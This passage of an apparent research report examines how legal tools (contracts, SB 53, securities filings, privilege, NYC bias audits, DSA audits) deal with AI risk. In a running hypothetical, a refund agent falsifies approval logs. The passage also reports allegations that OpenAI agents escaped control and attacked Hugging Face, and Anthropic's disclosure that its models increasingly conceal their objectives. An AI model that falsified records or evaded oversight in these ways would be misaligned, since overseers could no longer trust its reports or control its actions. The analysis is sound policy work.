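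A lawyer could follow all of this and still not know what to tell a client whose AI agent falsifies its records. *The AI Legal Specialist* (Fabiano, 2026) finds the same imbalance in academic work, which has concentrated on AI as a tool for lawyers and given much less attention to lawyers who specialise in how the law regulates AI. Fabiano writes that, in practice, data protection officers, privacy lawyers and compliance officers have added AI to their existing jobs. He is an Italian lawyer who practises in this field and wants a separate profession with its own defined competences, so he has an interest in finding a gap, but his description of it is plausible. A privacy lawyer who takes on AI will naturally ask where customers' data goes, and could miss an agent that misleads its supervisor without leaking any data.

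Fabiano's specialist would need a working knowledge of machine learning, explainability, bias, data governance, how AI systems fail and how to evaluate them. Training on the last two topics could cover deception or loss of control, but it could also fit the description by covering only inaccurate predictions.

The older rules of professional conduct offer a little more than the AI guidance. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, a lawyer may raise moral and social considerations as well as legal ones when giving advice. A company's lawyer who knows that an officer is breaking the law in a way likely to cause the company substantial injury must ordinarily report it to someone more senior, and to the board if necessary. The lawyer may also reveal a client's confidences to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. These rules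 could matter a good deal to a lawyer inside a frontier developer who learns of a failed safety test. But they were written for lawyers who can recognise the danger, and "reasonably certain" is a hard standard to meet when the developer's own researchers disagree about what a test result means.

### One clause on its way down the supply chain

Contracts can bind companies that statutes and bar opinions do not cover. A developer sells access to its model on conditions that include a usage policy listing forbidden and restricted uses. A software vendor whose product depends on the model can lose access if it breaks the policy, so it writes similar restrictions into its customer terms. A customer with some bargaining power replies with an addendum of extra clauses about AI. Lawyers call this process *flow-down*.

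According to Passador, the main tasks that the EU AI Act creates for in-house lawyers include negotiating such safeguards and working out who is liable for what. The analyst firm Verdantix, in its post *The Omnibus Might've Parked The EU AI Act For Now*, likewise recommends that contracts reflect how the act divides responsibility between provider and deployer. The firm expects buyers to use questionnaires to ask about a model's robustness, bias testing and cybersecurity.

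These contracts rely mainly on two kinds of promise. A *warranty* is a promise that something about the product is true, and the buyer has a claim if it is not. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover specified losses, usually the cost of claims by outsiders. The table takes the example of a developer that wants people to oversee any consequential action its model takes. The wording is invented, but the types of document are familiar. The last column applies the wording to the retailer's agent and its false refund approvals.

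| Document | Wording | Effect when the agent falsifies approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's usage policy | Businesses must keep a person in charge of consequential actions | The vendor points to the retailer's supervisors |
| Vendor's standard terms | The customer is responsible for supervising the agent | The retailer now carries the duty |
| Retailer's AI addendum | The vendor will maintain oversight controls consistent with industry standards | The vendor complies, because an approval step exists |
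| Warranty | The agent will perform materially as the documentation describes | The retailer has a claim only if the documentation mentions the limit |
| Indemnity | The vendor will cover third parties' claims arising from the agent's unlawful acts | The retailer gets nothing, because the lost refunds are its own loss |
| Questionnaire | Does a person approve high-value refunds? | The vendor answers yes and believes it |

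The developer originally required people to do something while the model is acting. By the end of the chain of contracts, the parties have mostly settled who will bear the blame, and nobody has agreed to check a refund. This is partly because the developer's usage policy mainly restrains customers who might misuse a model, whereas an alignment concern is about what the model does when customers use it properly. Companies can easily pass restrictions on customers from contract to contract, but they can't pass on a promise about the model's own conduct unless the developer makes one.

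The retailer's lawyer could draft a better clause. It might require a supervisor to approve any refund above $200, in a system the agent cannot alter, before the agent can pay it. Each month the vendor would compare the refunds paid with the approvals in that system and tell the retailer how many did not match. It would also report each mismatch within two working days and repay the money. A falsified log would put the vendor in breach whatever policies it had adopted, so the vendor would have a reason to find out how often its agent cheats.

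She may not get it. A retailer of this size often has to accept the vendor's standard terms. Even a willing vendor may have no matching promise from the developer, and would then bear the loss alone. Software contracts also commonly cap a supplier's liability, often at about a year's fees. A large bank, however, could insist on the monthly count, and once the vendor had built the software to produce it, supplying the same figures to the retailer would cost very little. A demanding customer's lawyer can therefore improve the evidence available to other companies.

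### When a safety promise becomes evidence

Kumayama and colleagues warned in a footnote that although SB 53 creates no new liability for harm, a framework published to comply with it may still fall under general California law, including the law against false advertising. Thirteen months later, the state sued OpenAI on a closely related theory.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) is based, according to its title page, on the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, not on SB 53. The unfair competition law bars business practices likely to deceive the public, and the state does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. Penalties are up to $2,500 per violation, and the total can be large because a court may count violations by the number of people who received a misleading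 statement.

OpenAI had told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. In its complaint, the state alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents then attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. The state also alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks and had broken its own internal policies. According to the state, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

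If the case succeeds, vague reassurance about safety will become legally riskier, and the lawyer who reviews a developer's next announcement will have to ask the engineers whether it is true. If the announcement says "We monitor our agents constantly," for example, the lawyer might ask who was watching on a particular weekend. That question is much more useful than most of the items in the client alerts because it concerns what people and systems actually did.

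The suit also gives developers a reason to disclose less. Boone reports that Bonta cited a research report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Other developers and regulators need findings like this, and the company's opponent in court is now using it. A cautious lawyer might conclude that her client should promise and publish less. OpenAI has not done that so far. Its spokesman told Boone that since the attack it had published detailed technical reports and independent ones, and had created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

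The language of Anthropic's safety framework has softened. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* described itself as a "public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3 introduced a separate roadmap of planned safety measures. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the roadmap contains public goals rather than commitments, and that almost nothing meaningful now binds the company's decisions to release models. By July 2026, Anthropic's transparency page also listed a separate Frontier Compliance Framework next to the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

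A lawyer worried about enforcement would welcome both changes, since it is harder to sue a company over a goal than over a promise, but that does not show that lawyers caused them. Competition between developers is at least as plausible a cause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. It also provides for regular risk reports and outside review of them. Readers may learn more about Anthropic's models from those reports than from the earlier pledge, even if they have fewer commitments to hold the company to.

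### What a developer has to tell investors

When a company first sells shares to the public, the incentive to say little about danger largely reverses. American securities law requires the company to describe the material risks of the investment in a registration statement (Form S-1). Investors who lose money can sue over a material misstatement or omission in the S-1, and the company cannot defend itself by showing good faith. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care. Everyone who works on the document therefore has a reason to disclose risks.

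Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A finance professor quoted there points out that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, but the content of Anthropic's was less ordinary. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the technology it sells. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. It also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure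 how aligned they are "may decline as a result".

Securities lawyers would pay close attention to the word "may". In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook over a filing that described misuse of users' data as a possibility, when the investors alleged that the company knew it had already happened. If Anthropic's researchers had already found that their ability to measure alignment had declined, "may decline" would invite the same complaint, so the lawyers drafting the sentence had good reason to ask them. This is one of the few places where ordinary legal work leads directly to the question of whether a model is hiding something.

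A company's filing may describe the risk less starkly than its own staff do. The State of AI, a small news site, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly some weeks before the company's S-1 filing that AI could kill all humans. He put the chance above 10% within the decade and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as prosaic. He thinks the company wanted to sound as normal as possible. Nolan, by contrast, calls the risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company about to go public. Both judgements are reasonable, since Nolan was comparing the document with other companies' filings and Mowshowitz was comparing it with what he believes about the danger.

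Risk factors also protect the company that writes them. An investor who has read that a model might escape its developer's control will find it harder to argue later that nobody warned him. Risk factors do not oblige Anthropic to reduce the risk, and they give the furniture retailer no claim if its agent misbehaves. But if a developer has told investors that its models are getting better at concealment, the retailer's lawyer has a good reason to ask the vendor how it would detect concealment.

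### Privilege and the report nobody writes

After something goes wrong, lawyers have another reason to limit who sees information. *Attorney-client privilege* lets a client withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. A related American doctrine, *work product*, protects material prepared because litigation is expected. Neither covers the underlying facts. A plaintiff can still demand the retailer's payment records, but may not be able to get the analysis of how the agent got around its limit.

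The best study of how this affects learning is about hacking. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people who deal with cyber incidents, including lawyers, forensic investigators and insurers. A hacked company often calls a lawyer first, sometimes one its insurer has approved, and the lawyer then hires the technical investigators so that privilege may cover their work.

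Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found that lawyers often restricted the investigation itself. Some told investigators not to recommend improvements, or limited their direct contact with the client's staff. Some preferred investigators who did not already know the client's network, because a court might regard an existing supplier's work as ordinary business. Lawyers also kept the findings from most of the client's employees and often asked investigators not to write a report. As a result, the people who had to repair the network might never see an account of how the attackers got in, and insurers could not learn which defences had failed.

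Lawyers had learned to behave this way from court decisions. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs a report that the security firm Mandiant had written about a large data breach at the bank. Mandiant had already been working for the bank under a similar agreement, and the bank had shared the report with about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountant. Partly for these reasons, the court concluded that Capital One would have commissioned much the same report even if it had not expected to be sued. To a lawyer reading the decision, the obvious way to protect the next report from disclosure was to show it to fewer people.

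There is still a serious case for privilege. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court extended it to employees' conversations with company lawyers, reasoning that a lawyer cannot advise a company properly unless its staff speak frankly to her. An engineer may not admit that he ignored a warning if he expects his words to appear in a legal complaint. Some companies might not investigate if every finding went to their opponents. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods partly accepted this argument and proposed keeping some confidentiality. Under their proposal, confidentiality would not depend on a lawyer's involvement, so companies would no longer have to route investigations through one, and it would come with duties to disclose specific forensic evidence.

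Their study relies on what participants reported, so it cannot show how many later breaches a fuller report would have prevented. Its findings also apply only partly to AI. A frontier developer tests its models in the ordinary course of building them, and a court would be unlikely to treat those results as privileged merely because a lawyer received a copy. Privilege is more likely to apply after an incident like the Hugging Face attack, when a lawsuit is plainly coming. It could also cover tests that a deployer's lawyer commissions to find out whether the company is breaking the law. Law firms sell such tests. DLA Piper, for example, has marketed "legal red teaming", in which lawyers and data scientists try to get a generative model to produce legally risky output. There seems to be no study of how often companies test AI under privilege, or of whether the engineers see the results.

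The California complaint suggests that investigators may receive little information from a company. The state says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The complaint doesn't show whether privilege was the reason, because a company can also redact documents for security or to protect trade secrets. SB 53 exempts the incident reports that developers send to the state from public records law, so other developers and deployers will have to rely on the anonymised annual summaries.

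A company can reduce the damage by running two investigations. After hackers stole payment-card data from the retailer Target in 2013, one team ran an ordinary investigation while another worked for the company's lawyers. In 2015 a federal court allowed Target to withhold most of the second team's work, partly because the plaintiffs could obtain the facts from the first team. The furniture retailer's lawyer could write the same arrangement into the contract with the vendor. The vendor's engineers would owe the furniture retailer a factual account of any incident, covering what the agent did, which control failed and what they changed, and the vendor's lawyers could withhold their opinion on who was to blame.

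## What did New York City's compulsory hiring-tool audits find?

Lawyers can often choose how much of an investigation outsiders see, but a law can require a company to publish the results. In 2021 New York City passed Local Law 144, which bars employers from screening job applicants with an automated tool unless an outside auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, call New York the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Researchers have since gathered more than a hundred of these audits, which provide unusually good evidence of what compulsory AI audits produce.

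### Who needs an audit, and who carries it out

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers employers and employment agencies that use software to score, rank or sort candidates for a job or promotion. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, after the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote detailed rules. The employer is responsible for complying, although a vendor usually builds and runs the tool.

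Suppose the furniture retailer uses its applicant-ranking software to hire staff for a showroom in Brooklyn. It needs an audit only if its managers consider nothing but the ranking, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other evidence. If the retailer interviews every applicant and bases 30% of its decision on the ranking, 35% on the interview and 35% on a work test, it needs no audit. Another shop with the same software would need one if it gave the ranking 40% and every other criterion less.

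An auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an official FAQ, explains that the city does not approve auditors and that a vendor may arrange the audit of its own product. The employer must then post the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the results for each sex and racial group. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool.

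That notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer may refuse. DLA Piper's client alert *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) calls this a right to "opt out", which overstates what the rules require.

No audit result counts as failing under Local Law 144. According to the department's answers, the law does not require an employer to act on an audit's results. A tool that rejected every woman would comply if the employer published that result and gave the required notices, though the employer would probably face claims under ordinary discrimination law. An employer that skips the audit risks a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use is a separate violation.

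### How to calculate an impact ratio

The audit consists mainly of two calculations. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. Its *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The impact ratio for women is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 40% divided by 50%, which is 0.8. This is exactly the threshold in the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb used by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces much of the law against job discrimination. The EEOC generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group. The rule is not the legal test for discrimination,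 and Local Law 144 does not adopt it.

Suppose another 20 people applied without stating their sex. The city's rules leave them out of the calculation and require the auditor only to report how many there were. The auditor may not guess their sex from their names. But the true ratio depends on which of the audit's two sex categories each person belongs to and how the tool treated them.

| The 20 applicants of unknown sex | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio for women |
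|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rules require | 50 of 100 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.80 |
| All women, none selected | 50 of 100 (50%) | 40 of 120 (33%) | 0.67 |
| All women, all selected | 50 of 100 (50%) | 60 of 120 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Ten men, five selected; ten women, three selected | 55 of 110 (50%) | 43 of 110 (39%) | 0.78 |

The published figure is 0.80 in every case. Gerchick and colleagues give a formula for the range. If the tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and the groups of *x* other applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

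Impact ratios are also unstable for small groups. In one worked example in the city's rules, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.789. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been about 0.90. The rules let an auditor omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This protects readers from such noise, but the smallest minorities often get no ratio.

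When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. But employers seldom interview as many as half of their applicants. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, even if the ten highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those ten.

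### Most employers published nothing

Early searches turned up very few audits. About two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that tips from lawyers and auditors, along with his publication's own searches, had uncovered audit results from five companies. Wright and colleagues then searched systematically, having 155 students act as job seekers and check 391 employers' websites for audit reports and for the notices that warn candidates about a tool. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

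The students found no audit for some 95% of these employers, but the study cannot show how many of them were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a hiring tool, or may have decided that its managers don't rely on the tool enough for the law to apply. It may never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may have had an audit done and decided that publishing the results was too risky, or have posted them where the students didn't look. Some of these employers are within the law and others are not. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which the absence of an audit cannot count as a violation because only the employer knows whether the law applies to it.

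Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, from July 2023 to early November 2024, and tried to find every audit. They found 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations, which contained 116 separate audits of particular tools and positions. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry survey had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. This gap doesn't measure lawbreaking either, since not all such software ranks people and some of these companies may not hire in New York. Still, it is hard to believe that so few large companies rely heavily on an automated score.

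Employers have a financial reason to decide that the law does not apply to them. Wright and colleagues calculate that an employer in breach every day for a year would owe at most $547,500, and that a discrimination case could cost far more. A published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the plaintiff in such a case. But the risk of a federal case may be falling. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking the protection against *disparate impact*, which forbids selection methods that unfairly exclude a group, even unintentionally. State and city discrimination laws would still give employers some reason not to publish a bad ratio.

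This discretion also makes the published results look better than they should. Gerchick and colleagues report that the 13 distinct audits in Wright's study gave 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspect that employer discretion partly explains this, since an employer that dislikes its results can conclude that the law doesn't cover its tool.

### What the published audits were based on

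Less reassuringly, Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of their 116 audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible, because the first is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits. An audit that covers every category in the city's example has 23 ratios. If each had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 61% of such audits would contain at least one low ratio. A single low ratio is therefore weak evidence against a tool, especially when the group is small. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the rate for a group of non-white applicants was less than four-fifths of the rate for a white group.

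Missing information did more to undermine the results. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Using their formula, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if every unknown applicant belonged to the group in question, which they admit is unlikely. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The true share could be lower than either figure, but it can't be calculated from the audits.

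Many audits revealed little about the employer that posted them. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of job. An employer already using the tool must contribute its own records, but there is no minimum share. An employer that supplied 40 applications to a pool of 40,000 would post an audit that almost entirely reflected other companies' hiring, including the scores they chose as cut-offs. Gerchick and colleagues noticed identical figures in audits posted by different employers, and thought it likely that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had all published results from the same analyses of tools made by the vendor HireVue. The rules may well permit this, but an applicant to JetBlue could not tell how much of the data came from JetBlue.

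An auditor with too few real records for a statistically meaningful audit may use *test data*, which can be invented. The city set no standard for such data. Of the 44 reports, 16% were based on test data, and another 9% were unclear about the type of data used. In at least one case, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores will be much the same for every group, even if the real tool scores groups differently.

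Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently, because they disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. No ratio should exceed 1, since every group is supposed to be compared with the most selected one, yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio that did. Gerchick and colleagues could not find when the employer started using the tool in 86% of audits, although the law requires that date, and in 62% they could not tell which jobs the tool was for.

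The auditors had some of the same complaints. According to a summary by Gerchick and colleagues, audit providers interviewed by Groves and colleagues said they had difficulty getting the data they needed. They also worried that the law's loose wording would let less scrupulous firms pick whichever data gave the best results. The data are hard to get because the law places the duty on the employer rather than the vendor. Wright and colleagues point out that the vendor holds the training data and controls the tool's inner workings, and that neither the employer nor its auditor can normally access them.

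Companies still advertised their audits as evidence that their tools were unbiased. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some for which the sex or race of the vast majority of applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed.

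### Enforcement by an agency without expertise

The department that enforces the law had not asked for that role. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council that her agency was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and that the previous mayor had given it no new resources for the work. She also said it had received few complaints, which is not surprising because a rejected applicant rarely knows whether a tool scored her or how much weight the employer gave the score.

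The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published a report in December 2025. According to DLA Piper, the report called the enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer she was accusing. They write for DCI Consulting Group, one of the busiest auditors under the law, which stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with those of two law firms.

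The Comptroller also repeated one of the department's reviews, which had covered 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, concerning the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results. Nobody had yet proved these violations, and one company could account for several. The sample favoured the department because it included only companies that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified as having published an audit. It left out employers that had published nothing, where the worst breaches are likely to be.

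Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller thought the law did give it this power, and criticised the department for rarely using it. The review of 32 companies shows that the department could at least read what employers had posted.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, check that audits are renewed each year, consult the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a way to find violations that nobody had complained about. It also did not commit to fully investigating the 17 potential violations.

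Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's April alert, *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), describes an early campaign against hidden fees, subscription traps and the underpayment of delivery workers. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy stressed enforcing existing city laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported that the department had a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and an interest in algorithmic decision-making. It advised companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

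The department is now better equipped to enforce Local Law 144, but hiring tools may not be a high priority. In August 2026, DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, explained what people can complain about but still carried a notice that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the council's newest measure, orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees and does not change private employers' duties.

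Better enforcement would fix only some of the law's problems. Inspectors could make employers post missing audits and could question an auditor's independence, but they could not object to a ratio of 0.5 or to an audit based on random numbers, as long as the employer had disclosed the source of the data and the reason for using it. Employers could also still avoid the law by changing how much weight they give a score, unless the city extended the law to every tool that scores applicants, whatever its weight in the decision. The city would have to impose duties on vendors to secure access to their data. Gerchick and colleagues propose a public register where employers must file every audit in a standard format, which would be cheaper and would help with all of these problems. They had spent hundreds of hours finding the audits, and some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with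 the new one at the same web address.

### What the law achieved

Before Local Law 144, federal officials would typically have had to pursue a discrimination complaint to see how a company's hiring tool treated different groups. The law made some of those figures public, and Gerchick and colleagues have collected them in an open dataset. The figures have flaws, which are known only because the law made the audits public. The law also created a market for a new kind of auditor, and eleven firms carried out the audits in the dataset.

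Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had avoided the tools altogether, apparently because of the law, even though the city was not enforcing it. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because the managers who replaced the tools may also be biased, and nobody has to audit them. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination.

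Lawyers have spread the idea of testing beyond New York City. In the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), two lawyers at the firm Nelson Mullins advise employers across the country to test their tools for discriminatory effects even where no law requires an audit, and to write audit support into their contracts with vendors. A Connecticut act that takes effect in October 2027 draws on New York's law but requires notices rather than audits. Courts there may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they hear a discrimination claim. If they give employers credit for testing without looking at the results, they will repeat the legal endogeneity that Edelman found in civil rights cases.

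### Bias audits and alignment concerns

A bias audit examines what a tool did, which is better than asking whether the employer has a fairness policy. Using real hiring records also avoids a problem with safety tests, where a model may recognise the test and behave differently, because the records come from ordinary use before the audit. Auditors lose that advantage if they rely on invented applicants.

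But an impact ratio is very weak evidence about a system's aims. A low ratio may mean that the tool has learned to favour something its developer never intended, such as a resemblance to the men a company hired in the past, which would be a modest example of an alignment concern. It could just as well mean that the job was advertised in the wrong places or that the group was tiny. A system with a good ratio may also be misbehaving seriously. If the retailer's refund agent falsified one in every 200 approvals for both male and female customers, its impact ratio would still be a perfect 1.0.

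Hiring regulators also had a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, decades before the tools arrived, and no equivalent exists for deception. An auditor looking for deception has to find rare events that the system may be hiding, and averages over thousands of decisions are not much use for that.

Null compliance is a less serious problem for frontier developers, because California's SB 53 applies above a fixed amount of computing power, and a developer cannot escape that threshold by giving its model less weight in a decision. Deployers are much more like New York's employers. They decide how far to rely on an agent, they depend on a vendor for its data, and few outsiders would know if they never tested it. The retailer's lawyer can at least avoid repeating the city's most basic omission by setting a monthly number of unapproved refunds at which the vendor must take the agent out of service.

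## How do accounting firms audit duties that have no fixed benchmark?

New York's auditors had a formula to apply, even though the city set no pass mark. Accounting firms working under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms, have to decide whether a company complied, but for the most important duties nobody has given them a formula. A service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" it creates, take reasonable steps to reduce them, and pay an outside firm to judge every year whether it has obeyed the act. Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them, according to Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

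### Why the act resembles frontier AI law

*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) sets out the four groups of systemic risk: the spread of illegal content; damage to fundamental rights; damage to elections, public debate and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health or people's well-being. A platform must consider how its design adds to each, including the design of its *recommender systems*, the algorithms that choose what a user sees next. The act does not specify how much of any risk is too much.

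The company writes the first assessment itself, as a frontier developer does under California's SB 53. It chooses the method, rates the risks and decides which safeguards are enough. European law requires the company to repeat the assessment every year and before it launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks. In both fields, an outsider checking the assessment has to judge the company's reasoning about harms that have no agreed measure. SB 53 does not require an outside check but European law does, so the European audits are a rare large-scale trial of requiring one.

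### From a company's claim to an auditor's opinion

An audit of this type produces *assurance*, an independent professional's conclusion, with a stated level of confidence, that a company's claim meets set criteria. For example, in the YouTube audit report published by Google (2024), management gives its own verdict on 65 provisions of the act, including those on systemic risk. EU rules require the auditor to reach "reasonable" assurance, the same high but not absolute confidence that investors expect from an audit of a company's accounts.

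Suppose a platform has to decide on users' complaints without undue delay. The auditor first sets *criteria* by deciding how long is too long, perhaps 72 hours. She then gathers evidence by reading the complaints policy, interviewing the manager, watching staff at work, and checking the time stamps on a sample of 200 complaints. Her conclusion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative, and she recommends changes if it is not fully positive. If she could not get enough evidence to decide, she issues a *disclaimer of opinion*, a statement that she has reached no conclusion.

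The platform then has a month to respond in an implementation report. It can decline a recommendation if it gives reasons. In its response to EY's second audit, Google (2025) explains why it will not follow some of the advice.

### What the first audits left out

The auditor chose the 72 hours in that example, but Facebook itself defined timely handling of complaints as 72 hours. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* draws on most of the first reports and uses EY's audits of Facebook and YouTube as its main examples. For its criteria, EY used the text of the act, plus "management's definition" where Facebook had one. The act also tells platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, which Facebook defined as seven violations in a year. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, so EY was checking whether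 Facebook had followed its own reading of the law. Publishing these definitions did some good, because regulators and campaigners can now dispute them.

Copying the statute's wording is a more serious problem in audits of systemic risk. The act requires platforms to assess such risks "diligently", and repeating that word does not help an auditor tell a diligent assessment from a careless one. Without criteria, an auditor can also miss a fault that others have already reported. Platforms must offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling the user, and campaigners had complained that this choice did not persist on Facebook and Instagram. EY did not mention the complaint, and Holznagel thinks this is because EY had never worked out what an effective choice would require.

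The evidence on systemic risk was mostly about procedure. At YouTube, EY inspected the scoring criteria, thresholds and reasons behind each risk rating, but Holznagel could not tell whether EY had questioned any of them or made its own estimate. Albert, who reviewed all 19 reports, found the same pattern. Auditors asked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a safeguard. In at least three audits, they recommended a clearer policy on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, without suggesting that any particular feature should have had one. A platform could pass all these checks while its recommender system was sending videos about self-harm to a 14-year-old, so these questions meet the test for flattening. The platforms' own risk assessments may also be poor. ECNL's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments under the Digital Services Act*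 (2026), which covers three rounds of them, concluded that in their present form they are unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability.

The firms also declined to give an opinion on algorithms. In its YouTube report, EY warned that algorithms may not consistently work as intended, and for that reason offered no conclusion "nor any form of assurance" on their design, operation or monitoring. KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn included similar statements. EU rules require auditors to test algorithms only if they still have "reasonable doubts", and Holznagel asks how anyone who had followed the news about recommender systems could have none. EY's reason for giving no assurance is close to an alignment concern, which a safety researcher would treat as a reason to investigate the algorithm.

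Finally, auditors often gave no conclusion where the European Commission was already investigating. For this reason, EY left out 14 provisions at Facebook and KPMG left out six at TikTok, including the main duties on systemic risk in both cases. EY said the Commission might hold significant contrary evidence. AliExpress and Instagram also received disclaimers on systemic risk. The platforms that most worried the regulator therefore got the least scrutiny from their auditors on the points under investigation.

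### X replaces a critical auditor

X, formerly Twitter, had hired FTI Consulting, which is not one of the Big Four accounting firms. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over systemic risk. FTI audited X from March to August 2024 and gave conclusions on the disputed duties despite the proceedings (FTI Consulting, 2024).

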